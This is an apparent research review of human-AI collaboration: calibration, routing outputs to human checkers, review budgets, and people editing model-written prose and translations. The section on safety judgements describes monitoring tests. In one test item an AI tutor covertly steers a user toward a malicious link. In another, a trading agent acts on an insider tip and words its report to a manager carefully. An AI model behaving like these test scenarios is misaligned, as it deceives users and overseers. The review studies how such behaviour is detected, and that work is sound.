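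Participants still relied too much on the AI when they had evidence to check. They used its verdict 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73.4% when it was right. Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the documents reduced these errors. They also removed the sources' names and told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and trusted a document more because it contained statistics, although a false document can contain them too.

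Who does the searching may also matter. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people rate answers from three chatbots. One group saw three fixed Google results beside each answer, another ran their own searches, and a third had no search results. Both groups with results rated false answers as less accurate than the third group did. Only the people who ran their own searches also rated true answers as more accurate, and they were more confident in their judgements. Fixed results may therefore make people more suspicious of false text without making them surer of true text. This matters for correction because a checker who doubts a true sentence may send it to be rewritten.

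### When a verdict helps

In two experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that talking to a fact-checking chatbot lowered people's trust in false information and raised their trust in true information, largely regardless of whether the chatbot's political leaning matched their own. But people also changed their judgements when the chatbot's check was wrong or inconclusive.

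An assistant that suggests answers without looking anything up can be worse than no assistant. Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers to each question, in random order and with a short reason for each. The assistant, Claude Sonnet, had no web search. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, the majority verdict was 26.3 points less accurate with the assistant than without it. Across all eight sets of tasks, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw the suggested answers were right on 20.6%. The comparison was not controlled, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Shi and colleagues recommend trying assistance that presents evidence, or asking for the person's judgement before showing any advice.

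Huang and colleagues did both in their study of AI-written research reports, and also showed the AI's verdict. After one round of challenges from an AI agent, the specialists were right on 80.4% of the planted claims, up from 60.8%. The agent alone was right on about 73%, so the two together did better than either alone.

The specialists were initially right and the agent wrong on 16.1% of the claims. They kept the right answer on 13.3% of all claims and gave it up on 2.8%. On another 28.0%, the agent was right and the specialists were initially wrong, and they accepted the correction on 22.4% of all claims. If they had always chosen the right answer when they and the agent disagreed, they would have scored about 89%, so they achieved roughly half of the possible gain over the agent. They had good reasons to be careful, since they were judging work in their own fields and their full pay depended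 on passing hidden tests.

Another way to avoid over-reliance is never to show people the AI's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this by combining judgements from ten existing datasets, which included news headlines, hotel reviews and medical images. In all ten, the method did better than showing one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 points in the pooled results. However, it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Where people given AI advice had done worse than the AI alone, the method narrowed the gap without necessarily closing it.

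The advantage of separate judgements over advice depends on how often the AI is right, which was 77% of the time in these data. Separate judgements did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did 11.9 points worse, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If those figures also held for Jain and colleagues' 280 doubtful sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, the advantage would shrink to less than two points.

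## Deciding which outputs a person should correct

Routing by the AI's confidence worked in the fact-checking study because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. Rishub Jain, who led that study, has since led two larger projects that tested routing on a much wider range of judgements, but routing helped very little in either.

### From a confidence score to a decision

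Routing starts with a confidence score for every answer. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Another is to ask the same question several times and measure the share of answers that agree, as in the fact-checking study. If the answers are free text, a program first has to group those that mean the same thing. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a small program, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether an answer is right.

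All of these scores can mislead. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, when asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a figure near 100% more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Agreement between answers can mislead because a model may repeat the same mistake every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers per question from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model in the family gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate. When it reasoned step by step before answering, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

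The next step is calibration, in which a program compares the model's confidence on practice items with known answers to how often the model was right. If the model was right on 140 of the 200 items where its confidence was 95%, the program replaces 95% with 70% on later items. In practice, the program fits one curve to all the practice items, either a smooth S-shape (Platt scaling) or a series of steps that never goes down (isotonic regression).

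The program then sets a confidence threshold by trying many values on the practice items. For each value, it keeps the model's answers when their confidence is above the threshold and uses people's answers when it is below. It picks the value that gives the most correct answers, and every new answer with a confidence below that value goes to a person.

### Good calibration with poor separation

A calibrated score can still be useless for routing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but the score gives no hint as to which answers need checking. The table compares such a model (A) with another (B) that is equally accurate and also perfectly calibrated:

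| Model | Confidence | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| B | 40% | 40 | 16 | 24 |

Suppose an editor has time for 20 statements and judges 60% of them correctly. Model A gives no basis for choosing which 20, so the editor replaces answers that are right 70% of the time with answers that are right 60% of the time. By the routing formula, accuracy changes by 0.2 × (60 − 70) = −2 points. With model B, the editor takes the 20 statements from the doubtful group, where the model is right 40% of the time, and accuracy rises by 0.2 × (60 − 40) = 4 points.

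The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is zero for both models. Researchers measure separation with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and model B scores 0.79. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports both measures for this reason.

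Calibration can't fix poor separation, because it changes the confidence numbers attached to the answers but leaves the answers in the same order. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), rescaling cut the calibration error from 0.36 to between 0.17 and 0.19, but more than half of the wrong answers still had overly high confidence. Training the model to state its confidence reduced the calibration error to 0.04 and the share of overconfident wrong answers to 3%. These results don't prove good separation either, because the model answered only about 27% of the questions correctly and could have scored well on both measures by always stating a low confidence.

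Jain's first follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a clear case of the problem. GPT-5-mini judged whether AI assistants were behaving suspiciously in 306 conversations and was right 76.8% of the time. Calibrating a confidence score based on agreement between its answers cut the score's error from 0.255 to 0.052 but left its AUROC at 0.514. The researchers tried 39 versions of the confidence score on these conversations, and none separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

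### Four extra right answers

The routing analysis in that study covered 1,586 items from eight existing tests. Some were about long stories or facts that people could look up, while others were logic puzzles, advanced science questions or the conversations just described. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and 420 people recruited through Prolific gave three to five answers per item. The participants could search the web and use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so the human-only results are not strictly free of AI help.

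Xu and colleagues used 634 items to calibrate the confidence scores and choose the thresholds, and the other 952 to measure the results. They tried three rules. One sent every answer with a confidence score below a threshold to people. The other two also took into account how confident the people were, and kept the AI's answer if the people were too unsure.

| Who answered | Accuracy on the 952 items |
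|---|---|
| People (majority) | 49.9% |
| AI | 68.9% |
| Best routing rule | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three of them from the fact-lookup set, and could easily be luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a difference so small.

Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's could have gained little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Even a perfect chooser would have reached about 78% accuracy. The routers found almost none of the questions that only people got right, and used the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of all questions.

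Routing was also less promising here than in fact-checking because people had no general advantage on the questions the AI was least confident about. Xu and colleagues found that on 122 such test items, the people's majority answer was right 35.2% of the time and the AI's 37.7%, so sending them all to people would have made the system slightly worse. Questions that required looking up a fact were an exception, with people right on 45% and the AI on 30%, though there were only 20 of these. A low confidence score shows that the AI may be wrong, but people may well find the same question just as hard.

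The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and the participants were not experts. Specialists might have corrected many more of its errors, particularly on the advanced science questions.

### Showing two answers, or splitting the task

Xu and colleagues then tried to make people more accurate on the doubtful questions. In one condition, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions:

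| What people saw | All 122 items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Question and the AI's top two answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |

The 5.3-point gain on questions the AI got wrong was not statistically significant. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The AI's suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. Someone who had missed a detail in a long story could go back and look for it after seeing the suggested answer. The suggestions did more harm on tedious questions, such as long logical expressions, where a careful person could have worked out the answer but took the suggestion as a shortcut. On some questions the AI's second suggestion was correct, but people seem to have paid more attention to the first.

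In another condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. Participants filled in the rest, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The results by majority vote varied enormously between kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Items | People alone | With the task split | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
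| Long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Suspicious behaviour, three tests | 17 | 57%, 17% and 100% | 0% on each | 86%, 83% and 75% |

Splitting works well for a question such as which politician took up a post in the year that two other events happened, because each part is a separate search and the model only has to combine the results. For the long stories, people contributed almost nothing, since the model answered 99.5% of the smaller questions itself. The split version only matched the AI alone, so the improvement there shows that the model could read a long story better than the participants could.

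The failures on suspicious behaviour came from leaving out the relevant question. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split the task into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, a draft report may leave out the one fact that matters even though every sentence is true, and checking the sentences one at a time won't reveal the omission. The failures on science questions occurred because the questions required people to combine several pieces of expert knowledge. In some cases, the model answered every part with high confidence and still got the final answer wrong.

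The groups are so small that one or two questions can change a percentage a lot. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the improvement consists of two correct answers.

### A larger test on safety judgements

In Jain's next project, the study by Shi and colleagues, the researchers looked for tasks on which people had more to contribute. The tasks, which covered 3,957 items, included deciding whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction and which statements about a culture were true. The researchers left out tasks that models already did almost perfectly, such as one on hidden flaws in code where the screening model scored 95.8%. The set therefore leaves more room for human correction than a random sample of AI output would.

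The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. The majority verdict of three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. People and AI were much closer in accuracy than in the study by Xu and colleagues. Always picking the right verdict when the two differed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human–AI pairing. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. Even so, the routed system scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone.

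That average gives each dataset roughly equal weight and includes some poor confidence scores. A simple rule did better when the researchers pooled all 3,163 test items. For each item, they collected five answers from the model and three from people, then used the answer from whichever group was more consistent. This raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%, a statistically significant gain, but perfect choices between the two groups would have reached 79.1%. The rule also saves no human work, because people must still answer every question.

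Setting a threshold on the model's confidence saves work, but it caught few of the model's errors. With Gemini 3 Flash, the fitted threshold sent only 54 of the 3,163 items to people. It caught 15 of the 418 items on which people could have corrected Gemini. A more complex rule, which used both confidence scores to predict how accurate people and Gemini would each be, chose Gemini every time and caught none.

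Calibration was part of the problem. The researchers fitted it to a mixture of datasets, and the remaining error was between 0.04 and 0.09 on the mixture but between 0.14 and 0.18 within single datasets. A publisher who calibrates a model on a mixture of news, recipes and legal text could make the same mistake, since the scores may be about right overall but too high for the legal text.

### Errors made with confidence

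The most useful human corrections were often on questions that the model answered wrongly every time. When Shi and colleagues asked whether a household robot should carry out a dangerous instruction, people often refused where Sonnet agreed. On 39 of the questions that people got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. The routing rule broke ties in favour of the AI, so it kept those wrong answers even when all three people agreed on the right one. In the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, two quite different kinds of router missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available, compared with only 3% to 4% in the other five datasets.

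Sonnet's uncertainty was also an unreliable sign that a person would do better. On cultural questions where Sonnet's five answers were split, people won 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet and lost 17, but on reasoning puzzles with split answers, they won 11 and lost 17.

A router can also assign questions by type instead of by confidence. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did well on simple searches and on spotting social manipulation, while the AI was better at long chains of facts and technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned these observations into written rules and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them to each question. The system scored about one point lower than the AI alone, but the difference was not significant. The rules evidently didn't carry over to the new tasks, and the model applied them inconsistently. Adding worked examples to its instructions changed its choice of who should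 answer for 20 of 54 logic puzzles.

Probes are more promising for confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested them on questions about finance, assuming that people could review only a fifth of the answers. Choosing answers at random would catch about 20% of the model's confident errors. Methods that relied on the model's output caught 7% to 25%, and two probes caught 26% to 40%, so even the probes missed most of them. Shi and colleagues tried probes and similar methods on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found that none consistently beat the better of the person and the model. Such methods also need access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the leading models rarely give.

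### When help removes the useful corrections

Assistance can make people more accurate on average and still make routing worse. As the fact-checking results suggested, people who saw three possible answers from Sonnet corrected far fewer of its errors. Shi and colleagues found almost the same with a version of task-splitting that ran on Gemini:

| Help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the benchmark model was wrong |
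|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

On questions the model got right, the three answers raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points and the split task raised it by 11.5 points. A routed system benefits little from these gains, because the router already uses the model's answer for most of the questions the model gets right. Losses on the questions the model got wrong matter more. When the researchers simulated routing with individual helpers, accuracy on those questions fell by 7.2 points with the three answers and by 1.7 points with the split task, though the 1.7-point drop could be chance.

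The researchers had tried to prevent this by not showing people which of the three answers was the model's top answer. Even so, when the top answer was wrong and another of the three was right, people who chose from the list rarely picked the right one, doing so 11% of the time on one deception test. The new way of splitting tasks kept the overall question in view and no longer failed completely on suspicious behaviour. But the model usually left people little to do. On the cultural questions, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

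In one example, a trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and told its manager that it had taken the tip into account but had not acted on it directly. The reference answer was "not deceptive", because the message disclosed the tip. Three people working alone agreed. Three others, who saw Sonnet's suggestions, all said the message was deceptive, although none was more than 50% confident. Sonnet's confidence was low, so a router would have sent the question to people, and would have got the right answer only if they worked without Sonnet's suggestions.

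These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues recruited the groups in separate studies and can't show that people were randomly assigned to each kind of help. One kind of help used Sonnet and the other Gemini, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Neither assistant could search the web, while the benchmark models could on two datasets, FACTS and CulturalBench. This could explain much of the loss in accuracy on FACTS, but not the losses on tasks that required no search. On detailed, unsafe plans for household robots, for instance, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the three answers and to 84.9% with the split task.

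### Choosing drafts under a budget

A person with time to check 100 drafts a day needs a ranking as well as a threshold. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the ranking should depend not only on how likely a draft is to be wrong, but also on how much harm an error would do, what the check costs and whether a reviewer could fix the error. Suppose that 40 of 100 technical drafts are wrong, but the reviewer would fix only 4 of them. Of 100 simpler drafts, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer would fix 16. The reviewer's time is better spent on the simpler drafts. In the paper's own test, checking a fifth of the answers caught almost the same number of errors under this ranking as under one based only on the likelihood of error, but it caught more of the errors that a reviewer could fix. That result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error are fixable.

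Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, worked out how to weigh the chance of an error against the cost of checking. They imagine an editor, who may be a person or a stronger model, and who either confirms a response or changes it. A selection method can go wrong by sending the editor responses that need no change or by skipping responses that do. The researchers proved that the best policy, for a given budget and a given limit on unnecessary checks, sends a response to the editor if

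> chance of an edit > base threshold + cost weight × cost of checking

If the base threshold is 0.3 and each unit of checking effort adds 0.1, a short answer that takes one unit to check goes to a person only when the chance of an edit is above 40%, and a long derivation that takes four units only when it is above 70%.

Nobody knows these chances in advance, so the method, EDIT, estimates them in rounds. A small language model turns each question and response into a list of numbers, and a simple formula uses them to predict whether the editor would change the response. After each round, EDIT adjusts the formula to fit what the editor did. It also raises the base threshold if the editor confirmed more responses unchanged than the limit allows, and lowers it if the editor confirmed fewer. EDIT raises the cost weight just enough to keep each round within budget.

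Mirrokni and colleagues proved that this keeps the share of unnecessary checks close to the limit whatever responses arrive. With their settings, the average share after 250 rounds can exceed the limit by at most 4.4 percentage points. There is no such guarantee for missed errors, because EDIT gets no feedback from the editor on the responses it skips. To estimate how many errors are getting through, an organisation would also have to check a random sample of the skipped responses.

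In the main experiment, Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answered questions from four tests. In each of 250 rounds, the editor could check at most five of ten responses, and each check counted equally toward that limit. In the main baseline, Llama itself was given all ten responses and the limit, and chose which responses to send to the editor.

| Test | Responses that were wrong | Errors found by EDIT | Errors found by Llama | EDIT's checks that found an error | Llama's checks that found an error |
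|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27% | 78% | 62% | 47% | 44% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 47% | 70% | 24% | 66% | 47% |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 56% | 41% | 22% | 75% | 75% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 46% | 64% | 31% | 59% | 45% |

EDIT found more errors on every test, partly because it used more of the budget. The published figures imply that it used about five checks per round on MMLU-Pro, while Llama used only about two and a half. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because they show how often a check found an error. By this measure, EDIT was clearly better on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, where the responses Llama picked were wrong no more often than responses picked at random would have been. On PopQA, checks were equally likely to find an error under either method, and EDIT found more errors because it checked more responses.

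A second baseline used EDIT's rules with random scores in place of predictions. It found between 11% and 47% of the errors, so much of EDIT's success comes from the quality of its predictions. The predictions may have been good partly because problems were repeated. The 250 rounds contained 2,500 responses, but MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so each came up about five times. EDIT could have learned to recognise problems that the editor had already corrected, which would not help with new drafts.

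No one edited the responses in this experiment. The corrections were simulated, and the program counted a response as needing an edit if it did not match the test's answer key. To check this method, a person reviewed 200 responses and reached the same result on 96.5% of them. But that person could see the correct answer, which an editor working on real drafts usually can't. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people without help were right on only 19% of the doubtful questions that the AI got wrong. A real editor might therefore approve many of the errors that EDIT finds, or replace them with new ones.

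## Rewriting the faulty passage

A program can check an editor's corrections to a science test because each wrong answer has one right replacement. Since a clumsy sentence can be rewritten in many ways, some of them worse than the original, studies of rewriting often rely on blind comparisons of the finished texts instead.

### How professional writers edit model prose

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They started from published paragraphs, mostly fiction from the New Yorker, with some travel, food and advice writing. GPT-4o turned each one into an instruction, such as a request to describe a city at sunset, and one of the three models wrote a new paragraph from it. They also prompted the models to avoid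 clichés and ornamental language. The new paragraphs averaged 205 words.

To decide how to classify the edits, the researchers first had eight writers edit 200 paragraphs and name each fault in their own words. The writers used about 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven categories. The 18 writers then made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and assigned each to a category:

| Fault | Share of edits |
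|---|---|
| Awkward word choice or phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition (stating what the reader can infer) | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple (overly ornate) prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tense | 17% together |

Most edits (74%) replaced text, while 18% mainly deleted it and 8% mainly added it. A batch of 25 paragraphs typically took three hours, or about seven minutes each. The researchers named the collection LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

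The three models' paragraphs had much the same faults in similar proportions, and the writers, who didn't know which model wrote each paragraph, rated them about equally. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the model-written paragraphs but was far less common in the published ones.

Professional editors also differ in what they change. Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one made 9.4 edits per paragraph while the other two made 6.0 and 6.3. The passages that two writers marked overlapped by 57% on average, but by only 23% when the category also had to match, because the writers often gave the same fault different names. There is therefore no single correct edit to score a model against.

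### The blind ranking

The researchers then had the models edit their own paragraphs in two stages. First, after seeing a few examples of the writers' edits, the model marked the faults and assigned each to a category. It then rewrote each marked passage, following instructions for that category that included 25 examples of how writers had fixed such faults. In a second version, the model skipped the first stage and rewrote the passages a writer had marked.

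Twelve of the 18 writers judged the results. They saw three versions of a paragraph in random order: the original, a writer's edit and a model's edit. Half of the 200 sets contained a model's edit based on its own marks, and half contained one based on a writer's marks. Three judges ranked each set, and no one judged a paragraph they had already seen. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst:

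| Version | Sets where the model marked the faults | Sets where a writer marked the faults |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's edit | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Model's edit | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Original | 2.55 | 2.47 |

The writer's edit came first in 65% of the rankings, and the original came last in 60%. So a 2024 model could noticeably improve its own prose without help, but not as much as a professional writer could.

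The model's edits ranked the same whether the model or a writer had marked the faults. An average rank of 1.99 among the three versions means that the model's edits lost to the writer's about as often as they beat the original. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting, rather than finding the faults, limited the quality of the final text. Having a writer mark the faults took time but apparently did not improve on the model working alone.

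This evidence is indirect, because no judge saw the two kinds of model edit side by side. Each average rests on 300 rankings, too few to rule out a difference of about a tenth of a rank. The writers' marks may have made little difference because the models' marks were already fairly good. The best models' marks overlapped with a writer's by 46%, not far below the 57% for two writers. That measure lowers a model's score for marking text the writer left alone but not for failing to mark faults, so it may overstate how good the models' marks are.

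In RefineBench, by contrast, the marking criteria helped models greatly, but those criteria described what a good answer had to contain. A mark on a dull sentence shows the editor only where the problem is, and the editor still has to think of a better one.

The judges came from the same pool as the editors. They had similar training and had all practised removing the same seven kinds of fault, so they may have favoured edits they would have made themselves. Ordinary readers might have preferred the writers' versions by a smaller margin, or not at all. Agreement among the judges was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

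### One sentence, edited twice

One draft described a man as a generous but modest tipper, "as if acknowledging a pact of respect". The model's rewrite kept the structure and swapped in near-synonyms, turning the pact into "mutual respect". The writer's rewrite had the man hand over his card, "always leaving a 22% tip". The model's version is as vague as the draft, while the writer's shows the man doing something and lets readers draw their own conclusions about him.

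The writer's improvement depends on a detail that wasn't in the draft. A novelist can invent the 22%, but someone editing a news report would have to find out what the man actually left. A model that imitates this editing on factual text may therefore make the prose livelier by adding false details. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't check for factual errors because most of their material was fiction.

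The models were best at making text simpler or shorter. They turned ornate phrases into plain ones, split overlong sentences and cut explanations tacked on after a comma. They were worst at adding specific detail. When asked to make a man's frustration more concrete, one model compared his face to a map of the city's corruption. They also sometimes replaced one cliché with another.

Models also make unwanted additions when they rewrite factual or political text. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026), in *The GDN-CC Dataset*, had four models rewrite comments from a French public consultation as short, self-contained arguments. Annotators with a background in political science then corrected the rewrites. The researchers examined 100 rewrites that the annotators had changed. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the citizen had not expressed, despite being instructed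 not to. In another 12%, the model had misunderstood the opinion or left out something important. The sample excluded rewrites that the annotators accepted unchanged, so these figures don't show how common such errors were across all the rewrites.

### Headlines written with a model's help

The writers in the LAMP experiment edited without AI help. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023) compared people working alone, a model working alone and three ways of combining them. The researchers recruited 40 freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing, and assigned ten to each of four conditions. Each person produced headlines for the same 20 news articles. The model was a 2022 version of GPT-3.5.

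In the simplest form of help, the model offered three headlines and the person picked one. In the second, the person first chose keywords for the model to emphasise and then picked from three headlines. In the third, the person could also edit the chosen headline. Another 20 freelancers then ranked six headlines for each article from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), considering taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth. The six included the published headline and one the model wrote alone.

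| Headline by | Average rank | Minutes writing 20 headlines | Minutes including reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original publication | 3.2 | – | – |
| Model alone | 3.2 | – | – |
| Person chooses keywords and a headline | 3.4 | 14 | 47 |
| The same, then edits the headline | 3.4 | 33 | 55 |
| Person chooses a headline | 3.7 | 11 | 56 |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 37 | 66 |

Choosing keywords helped people produce better headlines than they wrote alone, which is augmentation. No combination ranked above the model alone, which would have been complementarity. Ding and colleagues write that all three forms of help improved on unaided writing, but their tests show no significant difference between people who only picked a headline and people who wrote one.

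Editing the chosen headline took an extra 19 minutes and did not improve the average rank. Participants with this option edited an average of 8.5 of their 20 headlines, and most of the changes were small. One person toned down a claim that lawns were "ruining the environment" to "contributing to climate change". Such an edit may make a headline more accurate but less exciting, and the researchers acknowledge that counting errors by type and severity would also have been informative.

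The time savings are also uncertain. People who only picked a headline spent much less time on the headlines but more time reading the articles (45 minutes, compared with 29 for those who wrote alone). The differences in total time were not statistically significant, partly because each group had only ten people.

The result for the model alone rests on 20 headlines, one for each article, while each of the other conditions produced 200. All 20 evaluators ranked the same 20 headlines from the model, so a few lucky ones could have raised the average considerably. This may help explain the odd finding that a single headline from the model ranked higher than the one a person had picked from three.

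In the summary-editing experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people wrote better summaries than the model did, while here the model wrote better headlines than people did. In both cases, the edited text scored between the two. A lightly edited draft keeps much of its original quality, good or bad. So people who edit a model's draft produce better text than they would unaided if the model is the better writer, and worse text if they are.

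### Editing dialogue

A small trial with a newer model found gains in both quality and speed. In *LLMBERJACK* (Bottona, Penzo and colleagues, 2026), four annotators edited eight conversations assembled from messages by GPT-4.1. They had to change one speaker's messages to fit a given style, temperament and length, such as aggressive, informal and much longer. Each annotator edited half of the conversations unaided. For the other half, Llama 4 Maverick suggested rewrites, which the annotator could accept, change or reject.

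Two evaluators then compared the assisted and unassisted edits of each conversation, making 64 judgements on each question:

| Quality judged | Preferred assisted edit | Preferred unassisted edit | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| General quality | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| Length | 58% | 5% | 38% |
| Style | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Temperament | 56% | 31% | 13% |

The annotators also worked 83% faster with help, producing 0.86 tokens of finished text per second, compared with 0.47 without it. But they always edited the unassisted conversations on a topic first, so they already knew the topic, the speaker and the required style when they started on the assisted ones. This practice may explain some of the difference. Counting tokens also favours whichever method produces longer messages. Someone who accepts a suggestion and finishes a message twice as long in the same time appears to work twice as fast, even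 if the extra words add nothing.

The annotators found the model most useful for writing long messages and reorganising sentences, and less useful for small additions or cuts. They also had to remove interjections that the model kept repeating. The trial didn't test the model alone, so at best it shows that people did better with the model than without it. Bottona and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and did not test them for statistical significance.

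### Translators and marked errors

Professional translators have long revised machine translations. Models now do this too, and *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) describes the results as effective. A model can also mark the words that look wrong and leave the rewriting to the translator. The reverse arrangement, in which people mark the faults and a model rewrites them, did little to improve the LAMP paragraphs.

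Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 24 professional translators, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. They revised medical abstracts and social media posts translated by NLLB, an open translation model that is now several years old. In each language, three translators worked with no marks and three with each of these kinds:

- Marks showing what at least two of three earlier translators had changed, as an estimate of what a near-perfect error detector could offer.
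- Marks from XCOMET, a program that its developers had trained on errors annotated by people.
- Marks on words about which NLLB itself had been uncertain.

No kind of mark made translators consistently faster. The researchers also compared each translator's speed in the main task with their speed on a later set of texts without marks. On medical texts, two thirds of the translators who had used marks were slower with them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with them, some three times as fast. Translators may stop to check a marked medical term but quickly fix a marked awkward phrase in a post. Differences between individual translators affected editing time more than the marks did.

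The marks did change how much the translators edited, but in opposite directions in the two languages. The table shows the share of the text they changed:

| Marks shown | Into Italian | Into Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Earlier translators' changes | 12% | 10% |
| XCOMET | 16% | 9% |
| NLLB's uncertainty | 13% | 11% |

More editing isn't necessarily better, because people may change a phrase only because it is marked. To test for this, Sarti and colleagues took passages marked on the basis of earlier translators' changes and compared how often translators edited them with and without seeing the marks. Italian translators who saw the marks changed 37% of the marked text, compared with 18% for those who did not. For the Dutch translators, the marks made almost no difference, with figures of 26% and 28%. With only three people in each group, these differences could reflect the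 habits of one or two translators.

Other professional translators then rated a sample of the revisions for quality. Human editing brought most translations close to the top of the scale with or without marks, so the marks could raise the ratings only slightly. In Italian, the revisions made with the earlier translators' marks contained fewer remaining errors, but Dutch showed no clear advantage of this kind.

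The marks were more useful for serious errors. The researchers had planted 13 of these in the translations, for example by negating a statement or changing a number, and translators who saw the marks corrected 16% to 20% more of them than those who did not. Yet most translators said that the marks had neither influenced their edits nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting. An overall quality score can hide such a gain because correcting one number barely changes the average quality of a long text, even though that correction may matter more to a doctor than all the stylistic edits together.

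Sarti and colleagues did not test suggested rewrites or a model working alone, but they propose combining marks with suggestions so that translators can see why a passage might be wrong. That could save translators time, though it would also give them more text to check. Kim and Kim's Korean comparison found that even a small 2024 model working alone could match professional post-editors in an overall ranking. The two studies used different languages and texts, so they can't show whether a translator with marks would beat a current model.

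### Scientific abstracts

Researchers who edit an AI-written abstract may judge it partly by what they think of AI. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people with relevant expertise to prepare abstracts for an imaginary conference. Participants received either the published abstract of a computer-science paper or an AI-written version, and only some were told which. They earned a reward if reviewers accepted the result.

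Participants who didn't know the source edited the AI-written abstracts less than the human-written ones, often because they found the AI-written ones more readable. Participants who knew the source edited both about equally. Reviewers accepted abstracts from either source at similar rates. Careful stylistic edits improved an AI-written abstract's chances of acceptance, especially when the editor knew that a model had written it. Hazra and colleagues conclude that AI-written abstracts can reach the standard of human-written ones with little revision.

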